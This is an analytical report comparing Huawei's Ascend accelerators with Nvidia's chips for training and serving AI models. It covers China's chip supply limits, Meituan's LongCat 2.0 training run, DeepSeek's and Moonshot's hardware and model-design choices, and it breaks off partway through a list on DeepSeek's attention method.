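Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and its speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits and FP8 uses eight. A chip with FP8 circuits can typically do twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16, but the developer has to control the resulting rounding errors. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8. Huawei's 910B and 910C have no FP8 circuits, so they can't get this speedup.

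Training also takes far more memory than serving. To serve a model, a cluster holds the parameters and some working data for each conversation. To train it, the cluster must store the parameters, the latest correction to each one, and running averages of earlier corrections. With a common training method, this adds up to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes for a model as large as Kimi K3. Serving that model at half a byte per parameter takes 1.4 terabytes for the parameters. The 45 terabytes would fill more than 300 chips with 144 gigabytes each, not counting intermediate results.

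Serving a model depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. The first stage of serving is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once, and this takes a lot of arithmetic. The second is decode, in which the model generates the answer one token at a time and reads its active parameters again for each token. Suppose a model fits on one chip and uses 50 billion one-byte parameters per token. If the chip reads 4 terabytes per second, it can produce at most 80 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be good at decode and poor at training.

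Links between chips matter for both training a model and serving it to users, but training needs them across the whole cluster. A company can serve users from many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. In training, thousands of chips work on the same parameters and exchange corrections after every step, so one slow chip or congested link delays the rest. Mixture-of-experts models add traffic, because the router sends tokens to experts on different chips.

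Chip failures also do more damage in training than in serving, where a failure affects a few users. In training, one failure can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have a failure every 53 minutes.

Finally, developers need software that uses the chips efficiently. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is over a decade newer than Nvidia's CUDA and less stable. DeepSeek once failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with on-site help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei added hardware support to the 950 series for the way CUDA programs organise their work, which should make it easier to move those programs to its chips.

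### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The table compares single chips. Computing speeds are theoretical peaks in trillions of operations per second, and link speeds count both directions. The GB300 combines B300 accelerators with an ordinary processor, and its row gives the figures for one B300.

| Chip | First year | FP16 speed | FP8 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
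| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | none | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | about 500 | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | about 500 | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | about 5,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |

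The 950DT has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which is four years older, but its memory is larger and somewhat faster. It is slower than the 910C at FP16 because Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the calculating from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. A lab that trains in FP16 gains mainly from the new chip's faster links.

The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die with different memory. In a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu said the PR is for prefill and for recommending products or posts, while the DT is for decode and training. Xu described the memory in both chips as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI thinks the PR's memory is closer to the cheaper kind found in phones, because it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's and, in a purported photograph of the chip, sits too far from the compute die to be HBM. If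 Epoch AI is right, Huawei can make the PR without using any of its scarce HBM.

The Chinese chips' lower prices make up for some of the difference in speed. Blablová and Rahman report prices of about 16,000 dollars for a 910B and 44,000 for an H100 at launch, so both offered about the same FP16 speed per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs 20,000 dollars and a B300 costs 40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 2.5 times as much FP8 speed per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

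Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 B300s. At FP16, the Huawei system's peak speed is about 1.6 times the Nvidia rack's. All chips in either system can communicate at full speed at the same time.

Huawei can't maintain this in its planned 8,192-chip system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips shares links with other traffic. The 2 terabytes per second in the table is the total rate at which a chip can send and receive data, but two distant chips may not be able to exchange data that fast. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much slower traffic between distant chips is. Software can partly compensate by placing the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring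 chips.

### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip?

In July 2026 a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors appeared online. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on the work:

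| Comparison | Ascends per Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw speed and serving | 3 to 5 |
| Delivered training | 8 to 10 |

The memory ratio comes from the specifications of the 950DT and the GB300. If Huawei ships a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, as Epoch AI expects for 2026, the memory-size ratio would rise to three. The raw-speed ratio is about five when both chips use the same number format. For serving, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham modelled how many tokens each system could generate at an acceptable speed for users and got a ratio of 2.9 to 3.3, because decode depends heavily on memory. They also estimate that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the 910C uses roughly three times as much.

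The training ratio is larger because a chip delivers only part of its peak speed:

training ratio = ratio of peak speeds × ratio of the useful shares

A cluster's useful share is the part of its peak speed that goes into lasting progress on the model, after delays and failures. If an Nvidia GB300 cluster has five times the peak speed of a 950DT cluster with the same number of chips, and trains eight to ten times as fast, its useful share is 1.6 to 2 times as large. On this estimate, a job that takes 50,000 GB300s about five days would take the same number of 950DTs about seven weeks.

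The serving and training ratios are modelled rather than measured. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for Huawei's side of the training estimate that the chips run the model's calculations at 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. For a larger cluster of about 50,000 chips, they assume that training makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and communication delays. Going from 40% to 75% would almost halve the number of Ascends needed, so the evidence doesn't support a range as narrow as eight to ten.

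Liang's ratio is a useful check because DeepSeek runs models on both companies' chips. It fits the modelled range for serving. But Liang was speaking to investors as a founder and may have just divided one specification by another, and his comparison is not evidence that four Ascends can replace one Nvidia chip in pre-training.

### Whether the 950DT has shipped

In his 2025 speech, Xu said the 950DT would launch in the last quarter of 2026. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said that systems built from 950-series chips were already in commercial use. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei's cloud business planned to rent out clusters of 1,024 chips in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November. It is unclear from the announcement whether customers would get the PR or the DT, because the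 arithmetic speed Huawei quoted for the clusters is the same for both.

Better evidence comes from two installations described in ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of China Telecom started up a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster with room for 1,024 chips. In mid-November, a second 950DT cluster began operating in the southern port of Shantou, next to a landing station for undersea cables. It processes requests from customers abroad and sends back the generated text. The 950DT has therefore shipped, slightly ahead of schedule.

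But these two clusters are small. The Shantou project cost one billion yuan, about 150 million dollars. Even if the operator had spent all of that on chips at Epoch AI's assumed price, it could have bought 7,500, so the two clusters together have fewer than 9,000. Huawei has not announced how many 950DTs it has shipped in total.

The largest known order is from DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By peak FP8 speed, that equals about 80,000 H100s, enough to increase DeepSeek's computing power by at least 40% and perhaps to double it. But shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit Huawei's 2026 output of the chip to several hundred thousand, and Huawei has other customers to supply. Filling the order could take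 more than a year, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

The same report says that DeepSeek has no current plan to train on these chips, although Huawei designed them for training. This suggests that DeepSeek still prefers Nvidia for training, but doesn't prove that the 950DT is unfit for it. A company that owns both kinds of chip gets the most from them by training on Nvidia's and serving on Huawei's, because Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's least at serving.

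Other large customers also seem to want Huawei's chips mainly for serving. Liu reports in *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips before DeepSeek released V4 in April. Huawei's latest chip at the time was the 950PR, according to Digital Today, which also reports that the three companies wanted to sell access to V4 through their cloud services.

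The 910C is still the Huawei chip with the largest confirmed installations. In September 2025 Xu reported more than 300 systems of up to 384 chips each. A year later Huawei reported more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If every system has the full 384 chips, together they contain more than 384,000 910Cs.

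### Other Chinese chip makers

Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. It is the largest of Huawei's Chinese rivals for which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham give a figure. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 in use. Other Chinese makers of accelerators include Moore Threads, Enflame, the server-processor company Hygon and Kunlunxin, the chip business of the search company Baidu.

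A fast design isn't enough to make any of these companies a serious supplier. Biren's BR100 from 2022 had a peak FP16 speed of 1,024 trillion operations per second, slightly above the H100's. But export restrictions prevented TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, from supplying Biren with the silicon, and the BR100 never reached mass production.

A developer can't easily combine the smaller companies' chips with Ascends in one training run, because the chips use different interconnects and software. It can still use the smaller companies' chips for experiments, fine-tuning and serving, which leaves more Ascends free for pre-training. But those companies compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

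### Why Huawei can't make more

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very fine lines. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older machines and print each fine layer in several exposures, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

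SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. In mid-2025 Blablová and Rahman put its yield, the share of finished pieces of silicon (dies) that work, below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC on a similar process. Yield falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die area. If half of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies worked, about 66% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. A wafer would also hold about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 2.2 times as many working ones. This is probably why Huawei accepted a lower FP16 speed in its new chip.

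Until recently, Huawei could avoid SMIC's limitations by using dies from TSMC. TSMC made more than two million Ascend dies and shipped them to shell companies acting for Huawei, according to the estimate Blablová and Rahman cite. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, which contain two dies each. TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo, one of these companies. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Many of the chips in the estimates of China's domestic output are therefore Chinese designs that contain foreign silicon.

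HBM is now the tighter constraint. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, each holding 16 gigabytes, before the American export controls of December 2024. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to rely on smuggled HBM and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

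CXMT is expanding HBM production quickly from a low starting point. Epoch AI's model uses a forecast that the company will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A new wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the growth in 2026 won't reach finished chips until 2027.

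### Output in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators. For 2026 it expects 1.5 million from Huawei, the same number Huawei itself reportedly expected to ship, and 5.9 million from Nvidia. It calculates Huawei's total from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
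| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | probably Chinese memory other than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s in peak speed, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Half of Huawei's chips would be 950PRs, which Huawei doesn't market for training because they have too little memory bandwidth.

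The estimate of 320,000 950DTs is consistent with press reports of several hundred thousand, but Epoch AI made it before the launch, and the smuggled share is speculative. The estimate also assumes the 96-gigabyte version. If Huawei put 144 gigabytes in each chip, the same Chinese HBM would be enough for only 160,000 chips, the number DeepSeek alone wants.

### Huawei's plans

In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch its next training and decode chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned (Cooter, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, 2026). A 960PR is due in the third quarter. Xu plans for the 960 series to be twice as fast as the 950, and the 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second (ServerNews, *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027*, 2026). At 2,000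 trillion FP8 operations per second, the 960DT would be the first Ascend to match the H100's peak speed, and its memory would be slightly faster than the GB300's.

Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in speed per chip, measured in the 4-bit FP4 format, to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027. That forecast compared Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. If the 960DT arrives on the new, earlier date with the planned speed, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as the 960DT.

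Huawei's supply of HBM still limits how many chips it can make. Each 960DT needs twice as much HBM as a 144-gigabyte 950DT, so the same supply would make half as many chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents a year in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even in a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

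The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, would double the speed again and come close to Nvidia's B200 from 2024. For 2030, Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in its AI chips, stacking two layers of logic circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines. It is starting with phone chips, which are much easier to stack. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two good dies. At the same defect rate, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip would work, and about 1% of stacks would have two good ones. Nvidia reportedly plans to ship stacked chips in 2028, using a process that already fits far more transistors into each layer.

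## Large models reported to be trained on Chinese chips

On 30 June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 and said it had trained the model from scratch on Chinese accelerators. Meituan called it China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware, according to Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026). Chinese developers had previously used domestic chips mostly to run finished models or to train existing ones further, as xyzlabs points out in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to rely on Nvidia for their most important training runs.

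### What Meituan disclosed about LongCat 2.0

LongCat 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It uses 48 billion of them per token on average, but the number ranges from 33 to 56 billion because some of the experts return their input unchanged. Easy tokens therefore take less computation than hard ones.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, puts the training data at more than 35 trillion tokens. The launch announcement put it at more than 30 trillion, according to 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 chips and says it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

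Much of the engineering dealt with slow links and unreliable hardware. According to Meituan's account, summarised in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), the company grouped the chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines with fast connections inside each group, which raised training speed by about 30%. It also made the calculations deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result and any mismatch indicates a fault. The model's design also lets chips keep calculating while they exchange data between experts, as did that of its 560-billion-parameter predecessor, described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025).

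Meituan says it cut daily failures by more than 70% and made training 1.5 times as efficient, but it doesn't give the starting figures. It also hasn't named the chips or published the exact length of the training run. Outsiders can download the model, but they can't tell from its weights what hardware it was trained on.

### The arithmetic of the run

The rule of thumb from the first section gives the total calculation:

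C ≈ 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If LongCat used all its parameters for every token, the total would be 33 times larger. The rule leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with others in the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a fuller formula:

FLOP per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length

The second term matters most for long texts. Meituan trained LongCat on hundreds of billions of tokens of very long text, but these are only a few percent of the total, and the model's attention covers only selected tokens in a long text. The estimate is therefore probably somewhat low, but of the right order of magnitude.

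To turn the total into time, researchers also need the model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ combined peak speed of the chips

MFU falls as clusters grow, because chips spend more time exchanging data or waiting for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for faults below 30%. The time needed is then:

accelerator-days = C ÷ (peak speed × MFU × share of time spent training × 86,400)

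Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that Meituan used chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a peak speed of 376 trillion operations per second. At an MFU of 30%, the run would take just over one million accelerator-days without interruptions. Allowing for failures and restarts, they estimate 1.7 million, which implies that the cluster made progress about 60% of the time. On 50,000 chips, that is about 33 days. Across their full range, the run would take from 52 days if the cluster made progress 40% of the time to 28 days if it made progress 75% of the time.

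Meituan's own figures are consistent with this. It reports processing more than one trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion would take at most 35 days at that rate, and Tabbit says training took more than a month. At one trillion tokens a day, each of the 50,000 chips would average 67 trillion operations per second. That is 18% of a 910B's peak, equivalent to an MFU of 30% for 60% of the time. The launch version of the model card fits less well, because it puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", while the calculation needs about 25 million even without interruptions.

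The agreement makes the run plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because the token count, cluster size and daily rate all come from Meituan.

### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan said it used Huawei's software for communication between chips, which strongly suggests that it trained LongCat 2.0 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their chips support the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026), but that only means the finished model can run on them.

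Memory is the best clue to which type of Ascend chip Meituan used. Meituan said memory was its main bottleneck and that each accelerator had less than the 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H800. The 910C has 128 gigabytes and the 950 series has at least 112, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that Meituan used the 64-gigabyte 910B or a comparable chip.

However, a 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes each, and training software can treat each die as a separate device. xyzlabs report that many observers inferred from this and from the network speed that Meituan used 910Cs. The size of the superpods also supports this inference. If each machine held eight chips, a superpod of 48 machines would hold 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses 910Cs.

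The 910C is therefore at least as likely as the 910B. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 accelerators were 25,000 910Cs with two dies each. The estimate of 33 days would stay the same, because one 910C die is as fast as a 910B. If Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, a trillion tokens a day would use only 9% of their peak speed. The type of chip also affects how much of the hardware was Chinese, since some 910Cs contain dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

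### Where LongCat 2.0 ranks

On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Meituan reports 59.5% for LongCat 2.0, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. LongCat 2.0 trails GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on several other tests in Meituan's own comparison, including graduate-level science questions. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite independent benchmarks that put it near Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. According to xyzlabs, developers consider it weaker at coding than Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

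Meituan also points out that LongCat was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. xyzlabs considers this better evidence than a benchmark, because developers chose the model without knowing who had made it. But Tabbit notes that the anonymous version was free, so its popularity partly reflects the price.

A model's quality depends on its design, its data and the amount of calculation used to train it. The same calculation on Nvidia chips should produce much the same model, so LongCat's middling rank doesn't mean that its chips made it worse. Slower chips do make training longer and more expensive, which leaves a developer less time and money for trying out ideas.

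### What DeepSeek has trained on Huawei chips

Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek-V4 was trained on Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released the preview in April 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. Two months later, Shen wrote that V4-Pro had used Chinese chips only for serving. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Reuters report that DeepSeek did some of the training on Ascend chips, and note that Huawei's announcement didn't specify which stage.

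These accounts could all be partly right. "Training" can mean pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or even generating practice data with an existing model. The model being trained may also be a smaller one. Liu and Osawa report in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models* that DeepSeek decided to train some smaller models on Huawei chips but kept using Nvidia chips for its largest ones.

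The most detailed evidence is the leaked 42-page transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with DeepSeek's investors, which 姚 (2026) describes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. Speech-recognition software produced the text from a recording dated 20 May, and an AI system then edited it. The transcript doesn't separate the speakers and includes a warning that some numbers may be wrong. The recording isn't public.

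The meeting probably took place much as the transcript describes, though the evidence doesn't confirm any particular number. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the content, but that DeepSeek didn't answer questions. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by posts about his remarks. Bloomberg had not verified the posts.

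DeepSeek's total computing power was about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months, according to the meeting minutes reported in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. That is far below the 70,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents calculated earlier from the AI Futures Project's estimate. If Liang's figure is right, the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install would increase its computing power about fivefold.

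DeepSeek probably did not pre-train V4 on the roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators Liang mentioned, because most of its hardware arrived after about 20 March and the preview came out on 24 April. Five weeks is too short for a pre-training run of LongCat's size followed by post-training. The chips could have arrived in time to help with post-training.

The fleet's size is also consistent with using it to serve models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to the smaller V4-Flash, and that DeepSeek's paid demand is 3 to 10 trillion. The fleet could therefore serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, since the reinforcement learning in post-training consists mostly of running the model.

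Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority for DeepSeek and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. This implies that he didn't consider DeepSeek's existing Huawei chips suitable for its main training runs. Huawei's 950DT arrived roughly on that schedule, but DeepSeek reportedly has no current plan to train on its large new cluster.

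DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips, which the press reported in 2025, may help explain the caution. Liang sounded less worried about the software in May 2026, when he said that the ecosystem around Chinese chips is fine and that production capacity is the bottleneck, according to 凤凰网科技's transcript summary, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). LongCat is some evidence for his first point, since Meituan kept a much larger Chinese cluster working for a month.

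### Other training on Ascends

The 30% MFU in the LongCat estimate comes from Pangu Ultra, a model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Huawei knows its chips better than any customer does, so 30% is a favourable assumption for LongCat. At that efficiency, LongCat's pre-training would take almost six months on 6,000 910Bs, even without interruptions.

The evidence for Z.ai is much weaker. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* lists Z.ai's GLM, along with Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, among the models that Chinese chips increasingly help to train. The claim is about the models as a group, so it doesn't establish that Z.ai pre-trained a flagship model on Chinese chips.

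Technical papers show more clearly what holds Ascends back. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro further training on 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters to make it better at planning and scheduling problems. With the published software, the MFU was only 11.67%. Communication between chips took up 52% of the measured running time. DeepSeek's form of attention also slowed training, because it collects scattered pieces of data and leaves the chip's calculating units mostly idle. The team raised the MFU to 34.22% by reorganising the work and rewriting the slowest routines.

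The institute's result suggests that much of the Ascends' low efficiency comes from poor software that a capable team can fix. But the institute started from a finished model and trained it on far less data than pre-training requires.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated new training software from Zhejiang University and Huawei. The software trained a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 910Cs at 421,000 tokens per second. At that speed, LongCat's 35 trillion tokens would take more than two and a half years, so this was a test of the software and not a full training run. Each die delivered 67 trillion operations per second, and Meituan's reported daily rate implies the same figure for each of its accelerators.

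| Training | Chips | Scope | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | 50,000, probably Ascends | full pre-training | 18% at one trillion tokens a day; xyzlabs report over 30% |
| Pangu Ultra | about 6,000 Ascends | Huawei's own model | 30% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | Ascend 910Cs | further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% |
| Sun and colleagues | 384 Ascend 910Cs | software demonstration | 19% |

The two figures for LongCat can both be right if the cluster usually processed about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, or if the daily rate includes interruptions. Either way, Meituan's reported efficiency is within the range that others have achieved on Ascend chips.

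### What a model like Kimi K3 would need

LongCat's total of 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. Kimi K3 probably needed about twice as much compute as LongCat. It uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used, but if it used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat did, the rule of thumb gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate slightly more, 2.4 × 10²⁵.

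They estimate how long Huawei's newest training chip, the 950DT, would take to pre-train such a model:

| Number of 950DTs | Pre-training time |
|---|---|
| 27,000 | 90 days |
| 50,000 | 49 days |
| 81,000 | 30 days |

For 50,000 chips, the full range is 33 to 146 days, depending on efficiency and failures. The central estimate is fairly optimistic. It corresponds to an MFU of 30% at the chip's 16-bit speed, with the cluster making progress 75% of the time. If the cluster made progress only 60% of the time, as implied for LongCat, the run would take about 62 days. A developer that managed to train in the faster FP8 format could shorten the run considerably.

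Larger models would be much harder to train. According to Yicai Global, Liang said that the most advanced Chinese models use tens of billions of parameters per token, while the largest current models use roughly 800 billion. Training a model of that size on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or almost a year on 50,000 950DTs.

The final run may also account for a fifth or less of the programme's total computing, once experiments and post-training are included. The experiments require training runs that never become products. Meituan's showed, for example, that adding another 135 billion parameters of experts to LongCat brought almost no improvement. The team put those parameters into a table of common token sequences instead, after finding that such a table stops helping if it takes up too much of the model.

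If the final run uses a fifth of the total computing power, a K3-scale programme would need about 12 million accelerator-days, or eight months on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips, available for much of a year, could support such a programme. That is about a sixth to a third of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek's planned cluster would be large enough, but the company would have to find other chips to serve its users.

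## What Chinese labs have contributed in model design and post-training

Moonshot says Kimi K3's design and training methods need about 40% as much computation as Kimi K2's to reach the same error in predicting unseen text. Gains like this let a lab train a model of a given quality with fewer chips. Chinese labs describe their methods in long technical reports, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their flagship models work. Outsiders can therefore tell which methods Chinese labs were the first to publish, but not whether an American lab was already using them in secret.

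### Very sparse mixtures of experts

In each layer, K3's router scores 896 experts for each token and picks the best 16. Two shared experts also process every token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or 3.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six of 384 experts and 3.1% of its parameters.

If K3 used all its parameters, each token would take 27 times as much calculation. This 27-fold figure overstates the saving, because a conventional model would need far fewer than 2.8 trillion parameters to perform as well. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure covers the sparser experts and all its other changes combined.

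One problem with having so many experts is that those chosen more often get more training and are then chosen even more often, while the rest stop improving. DeepSeek-V3 countered this by adding a bonus to each expert's score and raising or lowering it by a fixed step after every batch. With hundreds of experts, a fixed step tends to be too coarse or too slow, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot instead calculates the bonus directly. If each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, each expert should get about 1.8% of the tokens, so Moonshot sets each expert's bonus to the value that would have given it that share of the last batch.

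The other problem is traffic between chips. K3 halves the length of the list of numbers that represents a token before sending it out. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that this lets K3 use 16 experts for the same traffic as K2's eight. Moonshot took this idea from LatentMoE, an earlier design by Nvidia researchers, and added a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range.

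DeepSeek's software works on one group of experts while the data for the next group is still arriving, which reduces the time chips spend waiting for data. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the speed-up at 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary serving, and DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. By the report's rule of thumb, a chip needs one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT would therefore need about 163 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of its rated 2 terabytes per second. With good software, slow links may hurt Chinese chips less than their specifications suggest, at least for this part of the work.

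### DeepSeek's compressed and sparse attention

For each token, attention calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of every earlier token and adds up the values vᵢ, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

The model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache. Both the cache and the work per token grow with the length of the text, so after a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons in every layer.

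In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed list per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. K3 uses MLA in 24 of its 93 layers, where it stores 576 numbers per token instead of 24,576. DeepSeek-V3.2 then added sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant entries. In V4-Pro, about half of the layers combine sparse attention with further compression:

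1. The model merges the entries of every four tokens into one.
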